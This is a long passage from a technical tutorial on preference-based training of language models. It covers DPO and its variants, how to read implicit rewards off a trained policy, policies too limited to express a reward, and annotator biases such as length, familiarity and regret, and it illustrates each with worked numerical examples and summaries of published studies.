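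They suggest that SimPO succeeds on fixed data because the dataset limits what the policy learns from and the fixed margin partly substitutes for a reference. To support the second point, they show that the reference's log-odds stay within a narrow range during DPO training. However, those figures are batch averages. The log-odds of individual pairs can vary enormously, as Yang and colleagues found for another model, and a fixed margin doesn't reproduce that variation.

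### Matching the shares of people's choices

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the reference for a different reason. They want the policy to give each response as often as people would choose it, which they call preference matching. In the example, the policy's probabilities would be (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), the choice probabilities under Luce's rule. A policy that only maximises reward would instead always give the most popular response.

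The ordinary KL penalty doesn't achieve this, even with a perfect reward. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds for two responses are the people's odds multiplied by the reference's odds. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, but the reference recommends tea nine times in ten. The trained policy then recommends coffee with probability

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 21%.

If the reference policy nearly always gives one of the two answers, the trained policy almost never gives the other, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. More labels can't correct this because the reward is already right.

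They then ask which penalty would produce matching. Let the policy maximise Σ π(y)·( r(y) + R(π(y)) ) for some function R. The derivation has three steps:

1. At the optimum, r + R(π) + π·R′(π) has the same value for every response.
2. Under Luce's rule, r = log π + a constant. So R(π) + π·R′(π), which is the derivative of π·R(π), must equal −log π + a constant.
3. Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

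The last two terms don't affect the best policy, so the penalty has to be the entropy bonus with a weight of 1. This is the same as using a uniform reference policy with β = 1, if the rewards are on the log-odds scale.

In practice this objective produced unreadable text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344 after training with the entropy bonus, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15 with the bonus and 5.48 with ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to the vast number of meaningless strings, which have the same probability as sensible text under a uniform reference and on which the reward model is unreliable.

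The solution brings the reference policy back as a filter. The entropy bonus applies to responses with a probability of at least α under π_ref, and the KL penalty applies to the rest. Among responses that meet the threshold, the optimal policy follows the choice probabilities exactly. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and α = 0.3, this method reduced the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, but perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6 and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

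However, a policy that matches people's preferences between texts may not match their preferences between opinions. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, and there are 10 sensible ways to recommend coffee and 40 to recommend tea, with all texts that make the same recommendation equally good. A policy that matches choices among all 50 texts would recommend coffee only 37% of the time. To reproduce the 70%, the developer would have to group the texts by what they recommend. The experiments don't test this, because they measure matching between pairs of individual texts, and against a reward model instead of people.

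Matching is also the wrong aim when the minority choice is a mistake. In the example, a matching policy would give the stock phrase to 9% of people who ask why the sky is blue. Xiao and colleagues accept this and aim for matching only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion. For factual questions, a developer would want the policy to favour the best answer more strongly than annotators do, which requires a smaller β.

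The argument for keeping the anchor is that people have judged only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the reference policy contains information from pretraining about which of the others are sensible. A uniform reference discards that information, while a supervised one keeps it along with the model's tendency to favour some sensible answers over others. Xiao and colleagues use a threshold to try to keep the information and remove the tendency, but a cut-off on the probability of a whole response also penalises long answers, since each additional token lowers that probability.

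## Reading a reward out of a trained policy

After DPO training, the trained policy and the reference policy together give an implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref). A developer can use this as a reward model to rank candidate answers or label new pairs, but its scores can be badly wrong even when the policy writes good answers.

### Scoring a response

To score a response y to a prompt x:

1. Run the trained policy on the prompt and response, and add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, leaving out the prompt's.
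2. Do the same with the reference policy that training used.
3. Subtract the second total from the first and multiply by β.
4. Compare the result only with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Applying σ to the difference between two scores gives a preference probability.

At β = 1, the optimal policy in the running example gives A, B and C the implicit rewards found earlier, 1.23, 0.23 and −0.77, which reproduce the annotators' choice probabilities. β only scales the gaps between rewards, so a developer who needs only their order can leave it out. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, chooses between two responses by comparing their log-ratios without β.

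The score has to match the loss used to train the policy. For a policy trained with IPO, β times the log-ratio gap estimates a difference between two Borda scores, not log-odds, so σ shouldn't be applied to it. A policy trained with a different divergence needs the implicit reward for that divergence.

Because of the prompt shift, implicit rewards can't be compared across prompts either. If another prompt has only two possible responses, both with a reward of 5, each gets an implicit reward of 0, which is lower than the 0.23 for the muddled answer about the sky.

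A policy's implicit reward also can't show that training improved the policy. Its average over the policy's own responses is β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is never negative, and its average over the reference's responses is −β·KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. In the example, these averages are 0.30 and −0.27. A policy trained on random labels would also score higher than its reference by this measure.

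### Scoring with the wrong reference

If a developer trains against π_ref but scores against another policy π′, the score becomes

β·log(π/π′) = β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log(π_ref/π′).

The last term is the error. It favours responses that are more likely under π_ref than under π′, regardless of what annotators think of them. The table shows scores for the same trained policy against three references.

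| Scoring reference (A, B, C) | Scores | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 (correct) | 1.23, 0.23, −0.77 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.03, 0.13, −0.18 | 0.475 | 0.576 | 0.552 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.56, 0.23, 1.02 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.170 |

Scoring against a uniform reference is the same as using the policy's log-probabilities alone. It puts B slightly ahead of A and nearly erases the preference for A over C. The reversed reference inverts the whole ranking.

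For real text, leaving out the reference can cause an error much larger than the reward. If the reference log-odds were as spread out as those Yang and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the error in each gap at β = 0.1 would have a standard deviation of 4.7, while the largest gap in the running example is 2.

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues scored public DPO models with and without their reference models, and accuracy was clearly lower without them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested implicit reward models that have no reference distribution in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, and concluded that the reference term doesn't explain why implicit rewards tend to be less accurate than those of a separate reward model. The two findings are compatible because the drop in accuracy in the first study comes from training with one reference and scoring with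 another. A policy trained and scored without a reference has a uniform reference in both places, so there is no mismatch.

A mismatch is easy to create by accident. Developers may publish a DPO model without saying which checkpoint was the reference, or fine-tune the policy further after DPO, which changes the numerator of the ratio. Updating the reference during training causes a subtler mismatch if the policy is then scored against the original reference. After one complete update on the same labels, the measured gaps are twice the true ones, so a predicted probability of 0.73 that A beats B becomes 0.88. Scoring against the updated reference gives the correct gaps.

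### When the policy can't express the reward

The formula for π* assumes that a policy can give the responses any set of probabilities. A language model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible texts, so there are rewards that no setting of the parameters can represent. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO learns in that case. With unlimited labels from annotators who follow Bradley-Terry, DPO finds the reward the policy can represent whose choice probabilities are closest to the annotators'. They describe this as projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards the policy can represent. Closeness is a sum of KL divergences weighted by the number of comparisons on each pair, as in the fit to choices that match no reward. Here, though, one reward explains every choice, but the policy can't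 represent it.

Their example has three responses, called good, best and poor, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter t and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. The reference is the policy at t = 0, which is uniform. Apart from a shared shift, the implicit rewards are βt, −βt and 0, so training can't raise the reward of the good response without lowering that of the best one by the same amount.

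Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the good and poor responses. Annotators' choices imply a reward gap of 1 between them, so fitting gives βt = 1 and a learned reward of about (1, −1, 0). The best response now has the lowest reward, although annotators would pick it over the good one 73% of the time. The expected reward falls from 2.00 to 1.97 at β = 10 and to 1.85 at β = 1.

| Comparisons (β = 10) | Learned reward (good, best, poor) | Policy | Expected reward |
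|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 |
| Nearly all good against poor | 1, −1, 0 | 0.367, 0.301, 0.332 | 1.97 |
| All three pairs equally common | −0.43, 0.43, 0 | 0.319, 0.348, 0.333 | 2.01 |
| Nearly all good against best | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.317, 0.350, 0.333 | 2.02 |

DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction if more than about 65% of the comparisons are between the good and poor responses and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. More labels or better coverage would not help, because the labels are already unlimited and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

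Reinforcement learning with the same limited policy and the true reward would choose a t of about −0.05 and raise the expected reward to 2.02. This comparison favours reinforcement learning, because in practice the developer has to fit the reward with a network that has its own limits. The example also shows that the best policy available can be a poor reward model. At that t, the implicit reward is about (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which ranks the good response below the poor one. This happens because the policy has only one adjustable number, and changing it to make the best response more likely also makes the good one less likely.

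Proofs that DPO works usually exclude this case by assumption. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every reward within a given range, and they note that the derivation of DPO needs this too. Even then, the known bound on DPO's squared shortfall from the best penalised objective is proportional to

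R²·e^(4R)·log(|Π|/δ) / N,

where R is the largest possible reward, |Π| the number of policies in the class, N the number of comparisons and 1 − δ the probability that the bound holds. Raising R from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee by about 218. (This is an upper bound, so real training may need far fewer.) Viano and colleagues prove that adding ratings of how much better the chosen response is can remove the exponential factor, if the ratings are accurate.

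#### AuxDPO

To correct the projection, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each response in the data an extra adjustable number δ and adds it to the implicit reward during training. Left unrestricted, these numbers could explain all the labels without any change in the policy. AuxDPO therefore allows only values of δ that would not change the policy chosen by reinforcement learning if someone added them to the reward. For a single prompt and a large β, this means

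Σ π_ref(y)·δ(y)·∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

where ∇log π_ref(y) is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make y more likely.

In the example, that direction is 1 for the good response, −1 for the best and 0 for the poor one. The restriction requires δ to be the same for good and best, so the true gap of −1 between them can only come from the policy, which makes βt equal to −0.5. Setting δ to 1.5 for good and best and 0 for poor matches the remaining gaps, with −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 for good over poor and 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 for best over poor. Because the fit is exact, the mix of comparisons no longer affects the answer as long as annotators see every pair.

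AuxDPO improves the policy but does not correct its implicit reward. After training, the reward computed from the policy alone is still (−0.5, 0.5, 0), and the δ values missing from it exist only for responses in the training data.

For a language model, AuxDPO adds two numbers per training pair and replaces the exact restriction with a penalty computed on each batch. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark. DPO raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 14.3% over the untrained model, and AuxDPO raised it by 32.4%. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy fell by 8.2% with DPO and rose by 18.4% with AuxDPO. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after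 AuxDPO.

AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when training was limited to the last layer or a small set of added weights, as one would expect if the limits of the policy cause the problem. But AuxDPO also beat DPO by a wide margin when all the parameters were trainable, so part of the gain may have another source. The experiments compare AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants but not with reinforcement learning, so they don't test the claim that AuxDPO matches it.

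### Predicting preferences on new text

Researchers use "accuracy" for two measures. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* counts a pair as correct if the policy gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one. The RewardBench 2 results for AuxDPO use the same measure. A test of the implicit reward has to compare log-ratios instead. The optimal policy in the running example ranks A and B in the wrong order by probability but the right order by log-ratio, so a low score on the first measure doesn't show that the implicit reward is poor.

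Early tests of implicit rewards gave conflicting results. Lambert and colleagues evaluated more than 80 models and found that those trained with DPO did poorly on existing test sets of human preferences. Tulu 2 70B, a DPO model, scored 97.5% on their chat questions but 52.8% on those older sets, where guessing gives 50%. Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model, scored 96.9% and 71.4% respectively. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and resist the effects of style, found that DPO models did better than reward models trained as classifiers. Both benchmarks compared public models with different sizes and training data, so the type of reward may not explain the differences.

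Razin and colleagues removed most of these differences. They trained an explicit reward model and an implicit one from the same language model, using the same comparisons and Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit model's reward is a weighted sum of the network's hidden representation, the list of numbers that encodes the text it has read. The implicit model's reward is the log-ratio. The table averages results over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

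| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

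The implicit reward did worse when the content was familiar but the wording was new. It did better when a model trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation for this improvement to future work.

A smaller experiment by Razin and colleagues isolates the effect of wording. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and agreement was the preferred response in every annotated pair. Both kinds of reward model learned to order the original responses perfectly. When every response was replaced with a paraphrase, the explicit model still ordered all the pairs correctly, but the implicit model got only about 2% right. Accuracy this far below chance means the implicit model had learned to prefer disagreement when the wording was new.

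The reason lies in how a training step spreads to other texts. If the hidden representations stay fixed, a step changes the explicit reward of a new response in proportion to

h(new) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) ),

where h is the hidden representation and the dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. A paraphrase of the chosen response usually has a similar representation, so its reward rises too.

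The implicit reward depends on individual token probabilities, which must sum to 1 at each position. Making "agree" more likely after "I" takes probability from other words, including "concur". A paraphrase of the chosen response that uses "concur" can therefore lose reward. Similarly, lowering the probability of a rejected word raises the probability of its synonyms. For one-token responses with fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that training never changes the reward gap between two tokens absent from the training data, so the implicit model's accuracy on them stays at 50%.

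They also reject the popular explanation that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. To rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin m, the policy needs to raise the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most e^(m/β). With m = β = 1, a policy that writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts could order every pair correctly and still write a correct answer fewer than three times in a billion. In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs, even though its policy never generated a correct route. The explicit reward was right on 98.0%.

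More recent evidence also favours separate reward models. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adapt to what a particular user wants. For each task they generated four responses in different styles, then four prompts that each suit only one response. The reward model released with Tulu 3 8B picked the suitable response in 62.7% of pairs, and the DPO model in 55.4%. When choosing among all four responses, the reward model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, where guessing gives 25%. The two models share the same underlying network, but the comparison controls for less than the one by Razin and colleagues, and language models wrote both the prompts and responses. The best of the 24 models tested picked the right response out of four only about half the time, so the task is hard for explicit reward models as well.

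For ranking ordinary chat responses, then, a developer with the comparisons and the budget should probably train a separate reward model. The implicit reward requires no extra training, though, and the results on mathematics and code are a reason to try both before discarding it. The implicit reward may also slow reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues found that it produces smaller reward gaps between responses, relative to its overall spread, and earlier theory by Razin and others links small gaps to slow progress.

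### Rewards for individual tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is one too:

β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = Σ β·log( π(token)/π_ref(token) ).

Comparisons of whole responses don't determine how much credit each token deserves, as Skalse and colleagues showed, and neither does perfect knowledge of the policy. So each term can't be read as the reward that annotators gave to that token.

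van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, state this result for general sequences of decisions. They study an agent that maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus, where a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later steps. Its behaviour stays the same if the reward for action a in state s changes to

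r(a, s) + c(s) − γ·E[c(next state)],

for any function c. Every reward that explains the behaviour has this form. Researchers call such a change potential-based shaping.

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each action determines the next state, and responses end, so we can set γ to 1. A KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus with β·log π_ref added to the reward, so it doesn't change the ambiguity. Each token's reward can still change by c(text before) − c(text after) without changing the optimal policy. When these changes are summed over a response, the intermediate terms cancel. If c is zero for every finished response, only c(prompt) remains, which is a prompt shift.

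Suppose that A and B from the running example both open with "Sunlight", while C opens with "Well". The reference policy starts with "Sunlight" 40% of the time, and then continues to A 25% of the time and to B 75% of the time. After "Well", it always continues to C. The table gives three sets of token rewards that lead to the same optimal policy at β = 1.

| Token or continuation | All reward at the end | Some reward for the opening | Log-ratio |
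|---|---|---|---|
| "Sunlight" | 0 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Continuation to A | 2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Continuation to B | 1 | 0 | −0.36 |
| "Well" | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Continuation to C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column, A's total is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, but the contribution of "Sunlight" differs between columns. If annotators cared only about the finished answer, the opening received no reward, even though its log-ratio is 0.59.

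That number measures how much the opening improves the prospects for the rest of the response. After "Sunlight", the best achievable score (expected reward minus the penalty still to come) is log(0.25·e² + 0.75·e) = 1.36, which is 0.59 higher than the best score before it, log Z = 0.77. The log-ratio of an unfinished response likewise measures how well it could still turn out, not how good the text is so far. A developer can use it to decide which of several drafts to continue, but not to find the words that annotators liked.

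A convention can make the token rewards unique. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, for example by giving one action a reward of zero. This is useful when some action really is worth nothing, such as declining to buy, but no token is an obvious choice for the zero-reward action.

### Checks on an implicit reward

- Recompute the DPO loss on some training pairs with the reference you plan to score with. It should match the loss recorded at the end of training. If it doesn't, look for a different checkpoint, a different prompt format, or prompt tokens included in the sum.
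- Collect repeated labels on held-out pairs and fit the annotators' log-odds to two quantities, the implicit reward gap and the reference policy's log-odds. The first coefficient should be near 1 and the second near 0. If the developer has left out the reference when scoring, the second will be near −β.
- Paraphrase both responses in a sample of pairs and score them again. Frequent reversals mean that the reward depends on wording.
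- Retrain with different weights on the pairs, or with more trainable parameters. If the ranking changes although the annotators' log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, the policy is probably too limited to express their reward.
- Train an explicit reward model on the same comparisons and collect new labels on the pairs where it disagrees with the implicit one.
- Judge the trained policy with new human comparisons or a separate reward model, since its own implicit reward always favours it over its reference.

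## When annotators respond to more than the reward

A fitted reward reflects everything that consistently moves annotators' choices, whether it comes from a separate network or from a trained policy. Value is only one of those influences. Annotators may also favour the response on the left, the longer one, or the one that sounds most like text they have read before. If a default term η collects these influences, the log-odds become

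ℓ(A, B) = η(A, B) + k·(u(A) − u(B)),

where u is the value of a response and k is the annotator sharpness.

### Defaults from costly attention

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) derives this formula for a person who must spend effort to learn how good the options are. Economists call the approach rational inattention because the person ignores whatever isn't worth the effort of checking. Such an annotator starts with beliefs about how good the responses might be, decides what to check and how carefully, and then picks the response that looks best. Each unit of information reduces her payoff by 1/k. The amount of information is the expected reduction in her uncertainty, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions she would have to ask.

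1. Let P(y | u) be the probability that she picks response y when the true values are u, and let P₀(y) be the average of this probability over all the values she thinks possible. The information she uses is the average of KL( P(· | u) ‖ P₀ ).
2. She therefore maximises the average of Σ P(y | u)·u(y) − (1/k)·KL( P(· | u) ‖ P₀ ). For each u, this is the penalised training objective with P₀ in place of π_ref and 1/k in place of β.
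3. The solution has the same form as the optimal policy, so P(y | u) is proportional to P₀(y)·e^(k·u(y)).
4. The log-odds of A over B are then log( P₀(A)/P₀(B) ) + k·(u(A) − u(B)), and the first term is the default.

P₀ plays the same role in the annotator's choice probabilities as π_ref does in π_ref·e^(r/β), but the annotator chooses P₀ as part of her strategy, whereas a developer chooses π_ref and keeps it fixed. Matějka and McKay show that she chooses P₀ to maximise the average of (1/k)·log Σ P₀(y)·e^(k·u(y)), which corresponds to β·log Z in the training problem. Her default P₀ therefore depends on the pairs she expects to see and on how much effort it takes to read them.

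Suppose an annotator compares a long response with a short one. In her experience, the long one is better by 1 in 60% of pairs and worse by 1 in the other 40%. Solving for P₀ gives the following.

| Sharpness k | Default term for the long response | Picks it when it is better | Picks it when it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 93% | 19% |
| 1 | 0.93 | 87% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 94% | 86% |
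| below 0.41 | no limit | 100% | 100% |

As reading takes more effort, k falls and the default grows. Below a sharpness of about 0.41, the annotator doesn't read at all and always picks the long response. She does this because she believes length usually goes with quality, not because she likes length itself. If a developer changed the mix of pairs or the time allowed, her default would eventually change too.

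P₀ also covers only the responses on the screen, which the annotator tells apart by what she can see at a glance, whereas π_ref covers every possible text. If nothing distinguishes the responses beforehand, P₀ is uniform, the default is zero, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. An annotator who can see that A′ is a paraphrase of A ignores the duplicate, so adding A′ doesn't take choices away from B as it does under Luce's rule.

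The logistic curve comes from measuring information by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given set of prior beliefs, other measures of information can produce any choice model that adds noise to values, so inattention alone isn't a reason to prefer Bradley-Terry. Xing also uses the formula only as a working model. The theory gives choice probabilities for one set of true values, and the win rate over many sets may have a different form.

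### Why choices can't separate value from habit

Xing allows both the default and the sharpness to differ between pairs, and proves that comparisons then can't determine the rewards. The proof is one substitution. Take any rewards v and any sharpness k(A, B) of zero or more for each pair, and set

η(A, B) = ℓ(A, B) − k(A, B)·(v(A) − v(B)).

Substituting this default into the formula gives ℓ(A, B), so the arbitrary rewards fit the data perfectly. Ruling out defaults constrains the rewards only a little, because any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair still fit if we set k(A, B) = ℓ(A, B)/(v(A) − v(B)).

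In the running example, the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Each row below reproduces them exactly.

| Explanation | Rewards (A, B, C) | Sharpness (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Defaults (A–B, B–C, A–C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Habit alone | 0, 0, 0 | any | 1, 1, 2 |
| Habit outweighs value | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 4 |
| Overlooked flaws in C | 20, 19, 0 | 1, 1/19, 1/10 | 0, 0, 0 |

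All four explanations predict the same choices, so they all pass the cycle test, and neither more labels nor a larger network can distinguish them. A Bayesian prior would favour one, but then the answer would come from the prior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in economics and machine learning, where several reward functions can explain the same observed behaviour.

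The proof relies on giving every pair its own default or sharpness. If, for instance, the annotators' only habit is a preference for the left side of the screen, a developer can measure it and subtract it. So recovering value requires a restriction on the annotators or a second source of evidence.

Low sharpness raises the number of labels needed, even when the developer knows the sharpness and there is no default. Under Xing's lower bound, telling whether A is better or worse than B by 1, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least 4 labels at k = 1 and at least 325 at k = 0.1. Asking more annotators is therefore a slow way to find a flaw that they all overlook.

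### Response times and gaze

Response times and eye movements could provide a second source of evidence. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap between the bars is known, on a scale from 0 to 3 in either direction.

Sharpness varied sixfold between participants, from 0.45 to 2.70 per unit of the gap. At a gap of 1, the least sharp participant would pick the better bar about 61% of the time and the sharpest about 94%. Decisions took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better but 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size.

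Gaze behaved like a default term. At a given gap, when people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, almost the same increase as for one unit of the gap. Xing notes that people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it, so gaze may not be the cause.

Xing argues that response times let a developer tell a near-tie from a large difference that annotators failed to notice. The experiment doesn't test this, because the difference between the bars was always in plain view and a large difference was therefore easy to see. If an annotator misses a false claim in a fluent answer, the falsehood can't speed up her decision, and she may take as long as she would over a true tie. The evidence better supports using response times to measure how strongly people prefer one option based on the differences they did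 notice, as Kaufmann and colleagues do.

### A taste for familiar text

Some defaults belong to the text and not to the screen. Zhang and colleagues propose that annotators prefer familiar text because people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily processed text as more truthful. They model the reward behind annotators' choices as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α·log π_ref(y | x),

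plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels. Here π_ref is a pretrained base model, whose probabilities serve as a measure of how typical a text is. A positive α means that annotators favour typical text beyond what its quality justifies.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired responses to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs, and measured how much log-likelihood explained the remaining differences in helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

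These figures are good evidence that people rate typical text as more helpful, but weaker evidence that this preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, relevance and organisation, and a base model may well assign higher probability to the clearer one. In that case, α partly reflects real differences in quality.

Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues measured the effect using the average log-likelihood per token, while their formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 200 tokens, a difference of 1 per token is a difference of 200 in total, so an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale is only about 0.003 on the whole-response scale. The measured effect would be far too small to have the consequences that the formula implies at α = 0.57.

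#### What familiarity does to the policy

If the base model is also the reference policy, substituting the biased reward into the optimal-policy formula gives

π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r_true(y)/β).

The reference policy now counts twice, once through the penalty and once through the annotators. In the running example, taking α = 0.5 on the whole-response scale and β = 1 for illustration:

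| | Value alone | With familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 0.611 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 0.658 |
| A over C | 0.881 | 0.751 |
| Optimal policy (A, B, C) | 0.343, 0.379, 0.279 | 0.204, 0.390, 0.406 |

Annotators still pick A over C three times in four, but the policy produces C, the stock phrase, twice as often as A. C is now the most likely response, although it is the worst. Training still raises the expected true reward from 0.50 under the reference policy to 0.80, but without the bias it would reach 1.06.

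Annotators' bias towards familiar responses also changes the effect of β. If all three responses are equally good, training on unbiased annotators' preferences leaves C at its reference probability of 0.6 for any β. With α = 0.5, that probability rises to 0.70 at β = 1 and to 0.985 at β = 0.1. Lowering β normally lets the policy move further from the reference policy, but here it makes the reference policy's most typical response even more likely. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an explanation of mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's responses after preference training.

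A developer who knew α could cancel the bias by penalising divergence from a flatter reference policy, proportional to π_ref^(1 − α/β). In the example, this reference is the square root of π_ref, rescaled, and using it restores the policy (0.343, 0.379, 0.279). But the developer can't determine α from choices alone, because a different r_true would explain the same labels at any other value of α. The correctness ratings in HelpSteer were an attempt to get that information from another source.

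#### Other sources of the same pattern

Annotators may not be the only cause. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The error had some basis in the reward models' training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two responses was structured, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. Reward model training had apparently amplified a modest pattern in the labels.

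Replacing human annotators with a language model doesn't avoid the problem. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models overrate high-likelihood text when they grade data descriptions and grammar corrections. A lack of variety isn't a reliable sign of familiarity bias either. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning left models either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

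*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) explains how inattention could itself produce a preference for the familiar. When it takes effort to tell which option is which, choices shift towards characteristics that are common everywhere. This preference would then result from limited effort, and more careful annotation might reduce it.

### Judging behaviour against the best alternative

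An annotator who compares unfinished pieces of behaviour may respond to what could come next as well as to the reward so far. The usual model adds up the rewards within each piece and applies Bradley-Terry to the totals. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead judge how far each piece falls short of the best possible behaviour. If every action has a certain outcome, this shortfall, or regret, is

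regret = V(start) − ( reward collected + V(end) ),

where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a given situation onwards. The probability of preferring piece 1 to piece 2 is σ( k·(regret₂ − regret₁) ).

Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step until it reaches an exit. A step towards the exit and a step away both have a reward of −1, so the summed-reward model predicts that annotators will pick each one half the time. The regret is 0 for the step towards the exit and 2 for the step away, because the robot wastes one step going out and another coming back. At k = 1, an annotator who judges by regret picks the step towards the exit 88% of the time.

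The difference affects what a developer can learn about the reward from annotators' choices. If we add 2 to the reward of every step, the robot gains by wandering and should never leave. But the totals of any two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so annotators who judge by summed reward would make the same choices as before. Annotators who judge by regret would choose differently, because the best behaviour has changed.

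The paper proves that, with unlimited and exhaustive comparisons, regret-based choices identify the set of optimal policies, whereas choices based on summed reward may not. The reward remains partly undetermined because the potential-based shaping described in the previous section can move credit between steps without changing regret or the optimal policies.

In the human study, people compared short stretches of behaviour in a simulated delivery task. The regret model described their choices better, and rewards fitted with it led to better performance. The paper leaves deep learning to future work, so this is only indirect evidence about judgements of text.

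The summed-reward and regret models agree when annotators compare complete responses to one prompt. Both responses have the same starting value and nothing follows them, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The models make different predictions when annotators compare openings, single turns of a conversation or steps of reasoning. In the earlier example, "Sunlight" can lead to a response worth 2 and "Well" only to one worth 0. If all the reward comes at the end, summed reward predicts an even split between the two openings, while regret predicts that 88% of choices favour "Sunlight". A developer who assumed summed reward would wrongly conclude from those choices that the word "Sunlight" itself earns 2 more than "Well".

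The log-ratio that DPO fits matches the regret model better. For an unfinished response, the optimal policy's implicit reward equals the negative of the regret when the regret is computed with V as the best achievable reward minus the KL penalty.

### Changing the presentation and adding known cases

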